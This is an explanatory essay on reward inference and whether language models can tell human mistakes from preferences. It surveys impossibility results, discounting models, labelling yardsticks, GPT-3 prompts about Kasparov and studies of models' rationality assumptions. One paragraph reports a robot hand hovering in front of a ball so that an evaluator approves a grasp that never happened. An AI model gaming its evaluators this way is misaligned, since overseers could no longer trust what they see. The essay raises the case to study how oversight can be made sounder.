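# Can language models tell human mistakes from human preferences?

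## Mistakes, biases and preferences, and why behavior cannot separate them

Reward inference is the task of working out what a person values from what the person does or chooses. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for what the person values more. Computer scientists have worked on the problem since about 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement learning, partly because engineers who write a machine's goals by hand often get them wrong. Economists have an older version called revealed preference, in which they infer what people want from their choices. Work in both fields has usually assumed that people choose what they consider best, perhaps with some random error.

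That premise fails often enough to matter. People press the wrong button, believe things that are untrue and give in to temptations they had resolved to resist. An observer who wants to know what they value therefore needs some basis for deciding which acts reflect those values. Some researchers have proposed using language models for this, since their training text contains many examples of people judging one another's motives. The problem predates this proposal, and a small example illustrates it.

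A woman says she wants to eat well but orders cake every night. Her *preference* is what she values, which may differ from what she does. If she values the cake more than anything she gives up for it, ordering it serves her preference, and she wasn't serious about eating well. A *mistake* is an act that fails to serve the person's own aim because of a slip, a false belief or a failure of reasoning. For example, she may have misread the menu or may think this cake has no sugar in it. A *bias* is a systematic tendency to depart from a stated standard of good choice or reasoning. If she always gives a treat within reach more weight than a larger benefit a few days away, she has a bias toward the present, judged by a standard on which a few days' delay should matter little.

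People can disagree about whether a biased order is also a mistake. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) treats actions as mistakes if people would not take them when able to fully assess the consequences. That covers the woman who is wrong about the sugar, but it is much less clear whether a woman makes a mistake if she knows exactly what the cake will do to her, orders it and regrets it by midnight.

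### A planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so p(R) = π. The planner captures all of the person's rationality and irrationality. An observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R from it.

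Very different pairs of planner and reward function can lead to the same behavior, such as ordering cake every night. A rational planner picks the option with the highest reward, so it orders cake if the reward function ranks cake first. An anti-rational planner picks the option with the lowest reward, so it also orders cake if the reward function ranks cake last.

A short-sighted planner can choose the cake even though her reward function favors health. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models such planners with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that arrives after a delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full size, where k sets how impatient the person is. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that k is 1, the cake is worth 4 when eaten, and the salad is worth 10, in the form of feeling well two days later. On Monday, planning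 for Thursday, the woman values the cake at 4/(1 + 3) = 1 and the salad at 10/(1 + 5), about 1.7, so she resolves to have the salad. On Thursday evening she values the cake at 4 and the salad at 10/(1 + 2), about 3.3, so she orders the cake, although her reward function still favors the salad by 10 to 4. If she also fails to foresee her own reversals (the paper calls such an agent Naive), she will make the same resolution for next week.

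A modeler who knows that a person discounts future rewards non-exponentially must still choose whether the "best" policy follows what the person plans in advance or what she wants when the time comes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the example of an agent whose best plan is to buy a gym membership and then exercise, but who would rather go home once it is time to exercise. Exponential discounting, which shrinks value by the same factor for every unit of delay, is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

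A helper that took the person for a cake lover would keep cake in the house, while one that accepted either of the other two readings would keep it out. Many more readings also fit the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that connects them. The planner can simply ignore the reward function and always return the given policy, so behavior alone cannot rule out any reward function. They also use earlier work on corrupted reward signals to give a lower bound on the helper's regret, which is the gap between what its policy achieves and the best that could have been achieved. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function, consistent with the behavior, on which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

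### Why more data does not help

Watching her for longer would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her policy, meaning what she does in every situation. Such an observer can predict her completely, so nothing she does could favor one compatible pair over another. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post on the same result, explains that evidence never shifts the relative odds of two theories that make identical predictions. An observer who starts out thinking the cake hater a thousand times less likely than the cake lover will still think so after watching ten years of dinners. Asking her does not help either, because saying "I wish I ate better" is also behavior, and treating it as sincere and well informed requires an assumption about her planner.

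More data can undermine a particular explanation. Suppose she starts walking home the long way round to avoid the bakery. A reward for cake alone now fits her behavior badly, but an observer can improve the fit by adding a liking for long walks. Evans and colleagues included that liking among the explanations they offered human subjects for a similar detour.

Economists face the same problem. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) starts from the observation that well-being can depend on the options a person had as well as the one she took. Someone might take candy whenever it is available, yet be happier when there is only an apple. If she never arranges to have the candy removed, she may naively expect to resist it, or she may be fully rational and hate admitting weakness by removing it. In simple settings her choices are the same either way, but she is making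 a mistake only if she is naive.

This differs from a milder ambiguity in reward inference that exists even when people plan perfectly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it fits the observed behavior perfectly, even though this reward differs from the true one. Experiments that change the person's environment may resolve this milder ambiguity, because different rewards lead to different behavior in the new environment. This works if the observer knows how the person gets from reward to action. If that is also unknown, the experiments don't resolve the ambiguity, because different planner-reward pairs can still explain the behavior in each new environment.

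### Why the simplest explanation is not the sensible one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and found that preferring the simplest theory still does not let an observer separate a person's mistakes and biases from their preferences.

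Any planner and reward that together fit the woman's behavior can generate it, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior itself. Two pairs come close to that minimum because each adds only a few instructions to that program, and neither leaves room for mistakes. In one, the planner is a list of what she does and the reward is zero everywhere, so she wants nothing and simply acts. In the other, the planner picks the largest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, so she wanted everything she did, including dropping the plate.

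Reversing both the reward function and the planner in the pair that a thoughtful friend would settle on gives another pair that produces the same behavior. The new planner treats every reward as its negative, so the two reversals cancel, and the program grows by only a few symbols. If those symbols add three bits, a learner that halves the weight of a hypothesis for each extra bit would still give the reversed pair an eighth of the original's weight, even though its reward function is the exact opposite of what the person wants.

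The claims about the pairs built from behavior and about the mirror image have been proved, given a reasonable programming language (one can always rig a language so that the sensible pair is tiny). The claim that the sensible pair is longer than the silly ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much a sensible pair has to specify, including the strength of every bias. For instance, it must specify why an irrelevant number seen beforehand shifts the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one referee called the corresponding assumption in the submitted version strong and unjustified, then found the reply convincing and raised the score. The conjecture could still be false. If something like the sensible pair is what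 actually goes on in the woman's head, that pair might be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behavior. The mirror image would then be only those few bits longer.

### Assumptions that do the work

Still, people constantly infer what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are premises that they cannot get from observing behavior, about which behavior counts as success or failure for the actor.

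Kőszegi and Rabin show how much an observer can infer from one such premise. They assume that a person's liking for money does not depend on how a coin lands. After three heads in a row, she turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. After three tails, she does the reverse. Given the premise, she must believe that a run of heads makes tails more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy. Knowing this helps to explain another choice. After three heads, she prefers a bet paying 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to one paying 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. Because she expects tails, she is in effect choosing 4 oranges over 5 apples. An observer who assumed she was reasoning correctly about the coin would have missed that she likes oranges better.

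Evans and colleagues expressed their assumptions as a list of possible agents, who may be impatient, misinformed or noisy. When one of their simulated agents ended up at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once, their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. A model without the impatient agents inferred a preference for donuts. The list included no anti-rational agents, so the model could not explain the choices as those of an agent acting against its own preferences.

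The most common assumption of all is that people choose noisily. For two options a and b with rewards r(a) and r(b), it reads:

P(a over b) = logistic(β(r(a) − r(b))), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the person picks the option they value more. When β is 0, they pick either option with equal probability. If the cake's reward exceeds the salad's by 1, they pick the cake 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3, and the probability approaches 100% as β grows. Only the product of β and the reward gap affects the choice, so a reliable chooser with a mild preference can look the same as an erratic chooser with a strong one. A β of −3 and a gap of −1 also give 95%, which describes a person who values the salad more but usually picks the cake. Researchers exclude this case by requiring β to be positive, which is a normative assumption.

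If β is positive, the formula implies that a person values more whatever she picks more than half the time. If the woman orders cake on 95 nights out of 100, it implies that she prefers cake, and another thousand nights like these would only make the estimate firmer. Random slips cancel out over many choices, but a bias pushes the same way every time, so a model that allows only for random error will count it as a preference. Developers use models of this family to train chatbots on people's pairwise choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the reward these models learn can produce useful behavior but does not measure welfare without further assumptions.

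A wrong assumption about people's biases can lead to large errors in inferring their preferences. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and then tried to recover their rewards. Treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could do worse than ignoring the person's behavior and keeping one's initial guess. Assuming the right kind of bias did much better in many cases, even when its assumed strength was wrong. Most of these experiments used tiny artificial worlds (the basic ones had ten states and two actions), so the size of the effect may not carry over to real people. Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody has access to a real person's true reward function. An experimenter could ask people for it, but would then need assumptions about which biases had shaped their answers.

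### Three yardsticks for a label

One way to separate mistakes from preferences is to add labels. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behavior on tasks where the reward is known, or where someone can label it, and learning from those examples how behavior relates to reward. This approach requires a standard for what makes a label correct, and researchers have used three.

An *answer key* is a verdict on each case that the researchers fix in advance, for example by the rules of probability. *Outside raters* are people other than the actor who judge the act. Evans and colleagues had 120 raters score explanations for why an agent had set out for the cafe and ended at the donut shop. "Temptation" scored highest, though the raters had already watched the agent go to the cafe twice, which must have favored that explanation. *Later endorsement* is the actor's own judgment, made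 afterwards, of whether the act was what they meant or wanted.

Judging the same act by different yardsticks can give different results, as in the Allais paradox, a classic puzzle about gambles. In the first choice, a person can take a sure $1 million or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the sure million. In the second, the options are an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people choose the chance of $5 million. This combination violates standard decision theory. Each choice includes an 89% chance of a result that is the same whichever option the person takes, and without that part the two choices are identical. Under the theory, a person should therefore choose the option with a chance of $5 million both times or neither time.

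Under an answer key drawn from decision theory, the mixed pattern is a mistake. Outside raters would disagree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 1974 experiments by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which answer was rational. Some participants changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one answer, so whether a person later endorses a choice can depend on whether anyone has argued with them about it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found that many people revised their choices to fit a rule they had said they wanted to follow but had broken. For these people, the answer key agrees with their later view. But if someone understands the argument and still wants the sure million, calling her choice a mistake means overruling her. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) similarly criticizes economists for treating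 departures from rational-choice theory as errors and then trying to reconstruct what people would have chosen had they reasoned correctly.

Of the three, later endorsement is closest to the definition of a mistake as a failure judged by the actor's own aim, but it is not the aim itself. The woman who says at breakfast that eating cake last night was a mistake may defend it by dinner. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports of their own values shift with details as trivial as question order.

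### Agreement corrected for chance

Whatever standard a study checks its labels against, it has to report how well they match, and the plain percentage of matches can be very misleading. Suppose people later endorse 90% of their acts. A labeler that always answers "preference" will agree with them 90% of the time without finding a single mistake.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that two labelers would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

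κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. For the labeler that always answers "preference", chance agreement is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. A labeler that flags 10 acts in every 100 as mistakes, is right about 5 of them and misses 5 other mistakes also agrees 90% of the time. Its chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so its kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. If people disowned half of their acts and the labeler called half of all the acts mistakes, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

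Because kappa depends on the mix of cases, a value from one dataset can't be applied directly to another, and statisticians disagree about how to interpret values in the middle of the scale. A high kappa also shows only agreement with the raters, who may be wrong. If outside raters misjudged what the woman wanted from her cake, a judge model (a language model that labels or scores human acts) could match them almost perfectly and be wrong too.

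## Asking GPT-3 whether Kasparov wanted to win

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a match against the IBM computer Deep Blue. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result allows the interpretation that, in any game he won, Kasparov wanted to lose and won by mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it ridiculous to take this interpretation seriously, so he questioned whether the result mattered in practice. Armstrong reports this objection and replies to it in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, a post he published by February 2023.

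The result bears on Russell's plans for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he lists three principles for building beneficial machines. The third is that human behavior is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. But he doesn't think behavior is enough. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he discusses the Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost to the program AlphaGo after playing one or more moves that guaranteed his defeat. Russell argues that AlphaGo should conclude that Lee wanted to win but couldn't work out the right move. To do so, a machine has to know something about how Lee thinks, because it "cannot assume he is rational". The two men therefore agree that an observer needs a premise about the person, and Russell argues that the premise is obvious for a champion playing for a large prize.

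Armstrong agrees that Kasparov was trying to win. But when Armstrong played chess against his young daughter, he sometimes tried to lose, without making it too obvious, to give her confidence. Sometimes he failed because he couldn't get her to notice the winning trick he had left open. Kasparov might also try to lose if he were playing his own daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars. An observer who sees only the board can't tell whether a weak move is a mistake or a deliberate kindness. The observer also has to know that people care more about US dollars than Monopoly dollars, although both are colored paper.

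### The prompts

Armstrong suggested that a language model could supply this kind of knowledge, and tested the idea on GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020. In his first prompt, he described Kasparov playing Deep Blue for a $700,000 prize and moving his queen to d3 when d4 would have been better, then asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win the match. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did, and cited his passion for chess, the money and the prestige.

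The second prompt kept the move and the question but changed the opponent to Kasparov's young daughter, "who he was trying to encourage to play chess". This time GPT-3 answered that it was hard to be definite, but that Kasparov probably cared more about his daughter enjoying the game than about winning.

In a third prompt, a narrator grew red in the face and shouted insults at some people. Armstrong asked whether the narrator wanted to help them, and GPT-3 answered no, since shouting insults usually indicates anger or frustration. Armstrong then asked whether the narrator would want to help in any context. GPT-3 answered that if the people had done something wrong, the narrator might have meant to make them aware of it.

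Armstrong concluded that human writing is full of normative assumptions, explicit or implied, and that a model trained on it learns them. Someone trying to infer a person's goals can then get the assumptions by asking the model. He claimed only that the model supplies the missing assumptions, not that this refutes the impossibility result. He also didn't claim that GPT-3's judgment was perfect, and he expected later models to do better.

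Someone still has to decide to trust the model's answers. Writing about motives is itself human behavior, so relying on it means assuming that what people usually write about each other's aims is roughly right. This assumption is reasonable for chess champions, but less so where people often misread each other.

### Stated and unstated aims

The prompts were a very easy test of the idea. Armstrong chose a handful of cases that he considered obvious and judged the answers himself, without comparing them with other people's answers. The daughter prompt also states explicitly that Kasparov wanted to encourage her, so GPT-3 did not have to infer this from the game.

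The Deep Blue prompt does not state Kasparov's aim, but the prize makes it plain, and GPT-3's training text probably contained many accounts of the match. In *There's No Shame in Losing to a Machine*, Kasparov (2017) recalls licking his wounds after the defeat, which fits GPT-3's answer. But almost anyone would have given the same answer, so getting it right is weak evidence of good judgment.

The two chess prompts differ in the opponent, the prize and the stated aim. A more informative version would have removed the words about encouragement, or put the $700,000 on the game against the daughter. Armstrong also asked only about Kasparov's aim, which doesn't settle whether the queen move was a mistake, because Kasparov might have wanted to encourage his daughter and still overlooked d4.

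The insults show how much a short description can leave out. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines Harriet, who is angry with little Alice for refusing to do her homework. Harriet is angry because she wants Alice to do well at school, so her anger is evidence that she wishes to help. GPT-3's first answer would have been wrong about Harriet. Its second answer allowed for someone like her, but only after Armstrong asked whether such a case was possible.

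A post called *Three anchorings* describes a harder test, in which people pay more for one batch of chocolates than for another in three situations that differ in one detail. The post classes the price difference as clearly a bias when that detail concerns a number, debatable when it concerns an attitude, and clearly a preference when one batch is delicious and the other disgusting. The Kasparov prompts include nothing like the debatable case, where a judge would be most useful.

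### Words and the world

Armstrong added two caveats. First, a language model works on descriptions. It might use the phrase "human flourishing" fluently but with a different meaning than people give it, and a system that pursued flourishing in that sense could do harm. Second, people themselves have no definition of "human" or "flourishing" that covers every future situation, so a system would have to extend these concepts to new cases roughly as people would.

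One commenter thought the first caveat was unnecessary because a model that learns the patterns of language also learns about the world. "Dogs are mammals," for example, is more common in text than "dogs are reptiles" because it is true. Someone replied that even a system with an accurate picture of the world could more easily reach a goal phrased in words by letting the words drift from their proper meanings. The commenter answered that this could happen only if the system pursuing the goal also controlled how the words were interpreted. The response was that a separate interpreter could still be fooled. By then the disagreement was about a powerful system that optimizes for a model's verdicts, rather than whether GPT-3 understood Kasparov, and asking GPT-3 about a chess match doesn't test what such a system would do.

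Another reader repeated the prompts on two versions of GPT-3. The reader got the same results as Armstrong with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained using human feedback. The original davinci model, which didn't have that training, produced a wide range of creative but unhelpful text. The reader asked who would give such feedback in future and what specification they would follow, since those decisions might affect the assumptions in a model's answers. The original model may have contained the same assumptions without revealing them, because a model trained only to continue text may carry on with the story instead of answering the question.

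### Asking the model or inverting it

One commenter, who called the impossibility paper "our paper", suggested inverting the language model. Given a description of a person's goals, the model can predict what the person will do. An observer could search for goals that would have led the model to predict the person's actual behavior, then train another system to pursue them. Someone replied that this seemed unnecessary because the model already infers goals directly from behavior when asked.

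The first commenter considered the direct route unreliable. Text of the form "this person did X, so their goal must be Y" is rare, and often inaccurate or incomplete because goals are hard to put into words. Behavior is easier to describe, so a model should be better at predicting it. The commenter also listed problems with inversion. Rewards written in ordinary language are hard to maximize, and a person's true reward function may be unlike anything in the training text. It is also unclear how to invert a language model in practice, and several reward functions may explain the same behavior.

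In terms of probability, inversion uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal given act) ∝ P(act given goal) × P(goal).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a player makes a move as weak as queen to d3 one time in ten when trying to win and half the time when trying to lose. When Kasparov plays Deep Blue, an observer starts 99% sure that he wants to win and is still about 95% sure after the move. When he plays the daughter, the observer starts at 20% and drops to about 5%. The move divides the odds that he wants to win by five in both games, so the opposite verdicts come entirely from what the observer believed beforehand. Inverting the model therefore still requires a normative assumption to supply the starting probabilities.

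The person defending direct questions meant asking GPT-3 several, including how to check a prediction about someone's preferences and what further information would help. That would have been a better use of GPT-3 than asking a single question, but nobody in the thread tried it.

### Later tests with unstated aims

*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger comparison. The researchers wrote 18 short descriptions of a game show in which a player heads for one of three trophies, sometimes through locked doors. Each description gives some of the player's moves but not her goal. Forty-six people each read seven descriptions and rated how likely it was that the player wanted each trophy. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions directly.

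The researchers' own system, NIPE, worked backwards from moves to goals by inverting a planning program rather than the language model. GPT-3.5 translated each description into code, and the program then computed which goal best explained the moves. NIPE's correlation with the average human ratings was 0.927, compared with 0.658 for GPT-4 alone and 0.100 for GPT-3.5 alone, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship.

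In one description, the gold trophy is 2 steps east of the player, Alice, the silver is 3 steps south and the bronze is 5 steps south. Alice walks 4 steps south. People concluded that she wanted the bronze, because she had walked past the silver. Asked directly, both language models wrongly favored the silver. NIPE also gives nearer trophies a higher starting probability, in inverse proportion to the number of steps needed to reach them, so the odds start at 5 to 3 in favor of the silver over the bronze. Alice's first three steps fit both goals equally well, but her fourth takes her away from the silver. Because NIPE assumes that players usually take efficient routes, that step was enough to make the bronze more likely than the silver.

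Ying and colleagues built that assumption in by hand with the noisy-choice model and its rationality parameter β. GPT-4 would have had to learn it in training, as Armstrong proposed, and it applied the assumption inconsistently. Its answers matched people's well on the simpler descriptions, but the correlation was close to zero when a key could open only doors of a different color. These results are several years old, and the researchers did not prompt the models to reason step by step, which they suggested might help.

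The test measures how well a system infers an aim, judged only by its agreement with outside raters. It did not require anyone to identify mistakes. Alice might have wanted the silver trophy and walked past it by accident, but the players were fictional, so nobody could ask them what they wanted. The researchers also excluded six participants who disagreed with the majority about the most likely trophy in at least five of their seven descriptions, which makes the human ratings look more uniform than they were.

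Later work, such as *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), still combines the two methods. Newer models also struggle with unstated preferences. The current version of *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) studies agents that must infer what someone wants from demonstrations of household tasks. It reports a success rate of only 52% on what it calls sequence-level preferences and describes the problem as "far from solved". After demonstrations in which someone always washed fruit before cutting it, Gemini-3.1-Pro often went straight to cutting. But the model worked from raw demonstrations, so part of the difficulty may be noticing the brief washing step. Armstrong's prompts had already singled out the relevant act and described it in words.

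*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose which goals to pursue in a learning task. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either settled on one solution and kept exploiting it or performed surprisingly poorly. This is some evidence against predicting a person's choices by asking what a model would do in their place. It doesn't refute Armstrong, since a model could describe human aims accurately without sharing them.

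### Mistakes that come from false beliefs

We can know that Kasparov wants to win without knowing why he made a weak move. He may have reasoned badly, or reasoned well from a false belief, such as that a bishop was on another square. If he had a false belief, telling him where the bishop was would change his move without changing what he wants or how well he thinks. An observer who ignores the false belief has to blame the move on Kasparov's reasoning or aims.

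The same problem arises when people rate the behavior of AI systems. A robot hand might hover between the camera and a ball so that it appears to be holding the ball, leading an evaluator who watches the video to approve of a grasp that never happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting such feedback with a model of the evaluator's beliefs.

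Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an evaluator scores each video by averaging the values of what might have happened, weighted by how likely she thinks each possibility is. She gives 1 to a grasp that she sees clearly and 0.9 to the hovering hand, because she is 90% sure that it is a grasp. If a learner treats what she thinks she saw as correct, it will assign hovering a value of 0.9. If it is also given her beliefs, it can solve 0.9 = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × h, where h is the value of hovering, and find that h is 0.

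Even if the learner knew her beliefs exactly, that may not be enough to infer how much she values each outcome. If she saw every video from the bad angle, was always 90% sure of a grasp and always gave a score of 0.9, the learner would have one equation with two unknowns. Grasping could be worth 1 and hovering 0, or both could be worth 0.9.

In practice, nobody has a table of an evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) to approximate those beliefs. These representations must reproduce the evaluator's errors. If the model correctly represented the hand as hovering, it would misrepresent what she believed. They discuss several ways to adapt the model, including a "belief prompt" and using an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training). Their theoretical paper includes no experiments,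 so it remains unknown whether such a model would reproduce a real person's misunderstandings.

Researchers can examine this more directly when the actor is a language model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) analyzes 3,194 decisions by the model gpt-oss-20b in a simple grid world where the best action is always known. The researchers train small classifiers called probes to read the model's beliefs and preferences about the state of the grid from its internal activity. They ask whether bad actions come from inaccurate beliefs, inappropriate preferences or a failure to act on either. They could not read a human evaluator's beliefs this way, and would have to rely largely on her own account of them.

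## Reading preferences from other people's choices

An observer who infers people's aims from their actions needs some idea of how reliably people act on those aims. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested what five language models assume about this. In one experiment, the models predicted which gambles people would choose. In the other, the models inferred preferences from people's choices, and the researchers compared these inferences with those of human observers.

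### Predicting which gamble people take

The human data came from choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems in which people choose between two gambling machines. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. Liu and colleagues used 9,831 of the problems, leaving out those in which participants couldn't see the probabilities or got no feedback.

*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the collection, gives an example. Machine A pays $26 with a 95% chance and loses $1 with a 5% chance. Machine B pays $21 with a 95% chance and $23 with a 5% chance. Participants, all workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, received a tenth of what their machine paid, or nothing if it lost money.

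The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For machine A it is 0.95 × 26 − 0.05 × 1 = $24.65, and for machine B it is 0.95 × 21 + 0.05 × 23 = $21.10. Liu and colleagues call it rational to choose the machine with the higher expected value. Many economists would find this too strict. Someone who picks B gives up $3.55 on average to avoid a one-in-twenty chance of losing $1. She may want that trade, or she may have misread the machines, and her choice would be the same either way.

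The main prompt described a person choosing between two machines "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received" and asked which one the person would choose. A second prompt asked what percentage of people would choose each machine, and a third told the model to make the choice itself. Each prompt had two versions, one that asked for an answer with no explanation and one that told the model to think step by step. To save money, the researchers gave Claude 3 Opus only the main prompt.

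With step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions followed expected value much more closely than people's choices did:

| | Correlation with the higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | |

Liu and colleagues also report mean squared errors, which are consistent with scoring each problem only by which machine most participants preferred. If they scored it this way, most participants favored the machine with the lower expected value in about 26% of problems, while GPT-4o predicted they would in about 3%.

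Without step-by-step reasoning, the models followed expected value less closely than people did, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41, but they still did not predict people's choices well. The researchers fitted 18 theories of human choice to the answers GPT-4-Turbo gave without reasoning. The best fit was a mixture in which the model usually weighed the probabilities correctly but sometimes ignored them. In the *SimBench* example, a chooser who ignored the probabilities would average the payoffs, get $12.50 for A and $22 for B, and take B, a mistake that would look like caution.

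Reasoning raised GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with people's choices slightly, from 0.60 to 0.64, but its mean squared error also rose, from 0.14 to 0.16. One likely cause of the higher error is that the model gave the same answer every time when it reasoned. This amounted to predicting that everyone would pick the same machine, when people usually split between the two.

The other prompts gave similar results. When the GPT-4 models reasoned and then chose for themselves, their choices correlated at 0.91 and 0.93 with which option had the higher expected value. Liu and colleagues also gave the imaginary chooser an age and a sex, which made little difference. When they told GPT-4o that the chooser was a monkey, its predictions became less rational and closer to people's actual choices, with a correlation of 0.63, compared with at most 0.55 for the human profiles. GPT-4o could therefore predict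 less rational choices, but did so less when the chooser was human.

The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. If a prompt states that someone's goal is to maximize dollars, it makes sense for a model to calculate which machine pays more on average. A prompt that left out the goal might have produced different predictions.

### Evidence from newer models

These models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the prediction experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest test, *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), evaluated 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tasks, the models predicted what people did in economic games, either one person at a time or across a population. General-purpose models predicted the average response better than models trained on behavioral data, but they underestimated how much people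 differ. This resembles the all-or-nothing predictions in the gambling experiment, but it does not show that the newer models overestimate how rational people are, because predictions can vary too little around any average, including an irrational one.

More research exists on how newer models themselves choose between gambles. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with the choices that maximize expected payoff. People's choices correlated at only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to maximize it. No leading model's choices correlated above 0.42 with people's. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounted for much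 of the difference between models that maximized expected payoff and models that did not.

A table in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) shows how closely some models follow expected value. GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99% of the time when it was worth more on average than a sure amount, and 3% of the time when it was worth less. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 84% and 11%. When the two options were worth the same on average, GPT-5.2 gambled 28% of the time, so in those cases it leaned toward the sure amount.

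According to *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), newer models have improved by acting on expected value more consistently and disregarding other details, not by learning to calculate it. Most older models could already calculate it, and usually stated the correct figure even when they chose something else.

A model's own choices are only indirect evidence of what it expects from people. In Liu and colleagues' experiment the two were nearly the same, but a newer model could maximize expected value in its own choices and still know that people don't. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. Instructions could move OpenAI's o3 closer to optimal judgments about games, but it was harder to make GPT-5 simulate a human novice.

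Language models may also overestimate how cautious people are. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared people's real lottery choices with those GPT-4o and o1-mini made when simulating the same people. Both models' choices were more risk-averse than the real ones, though o1-mini's were closer. An observer relying on such a model might see a cautious choice as typical and fail to notice when it reveals something about the person.

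### Agreement between observers

Liu and colleagues based their second experiment on a 2017 study by the psychologists Jern, Lucas and Kemp. Participants in that study saw 47 choices between bags of candy. They ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular candy. They knew what was in each bag but not how much anyone liked the other candies.

Someone who takes a bag holding one black candy instead of a bag holding a red, a brown, a yellow and a blue one probably likes black a lot. If the only bag on offer holds a black candy and three others, we learn nothing about a person's tastes when they take it. Another version of the study replaced the candies with electric shocks, which makes the inference harder because taking one shock instead of two is weak evidence of which shock the person minds least.

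GPT-4-Turbo could not rank 47 choices at once, so the researchers showed the models two choices at a time, asked which was stronger evidence of a preference, and built a ranking from all 1,081 pairs. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking for candies and 0.87 for shocks. Llama-3-8B had the lowest correlations, 0.66 and 0.53. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.51.

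Jern and colleagues compared the human ranking with that of an ideal observer, which adds up the value of the items in each bag, assumes that people choose between bags according to the noisy-choice formula, and inverts that formula with Bayes' rule. For candies, the ideal observer's ranking correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking and about 0.95 with GPT-4o's. For shocks, the best version of the ideal observer correlated at 0.93 with the human ranking but only 0.74 with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's ranking of the shocks was closer to people's than to the ideal observer's. Liu and colleagues suggest that models and people may use some of the same shortcuts.

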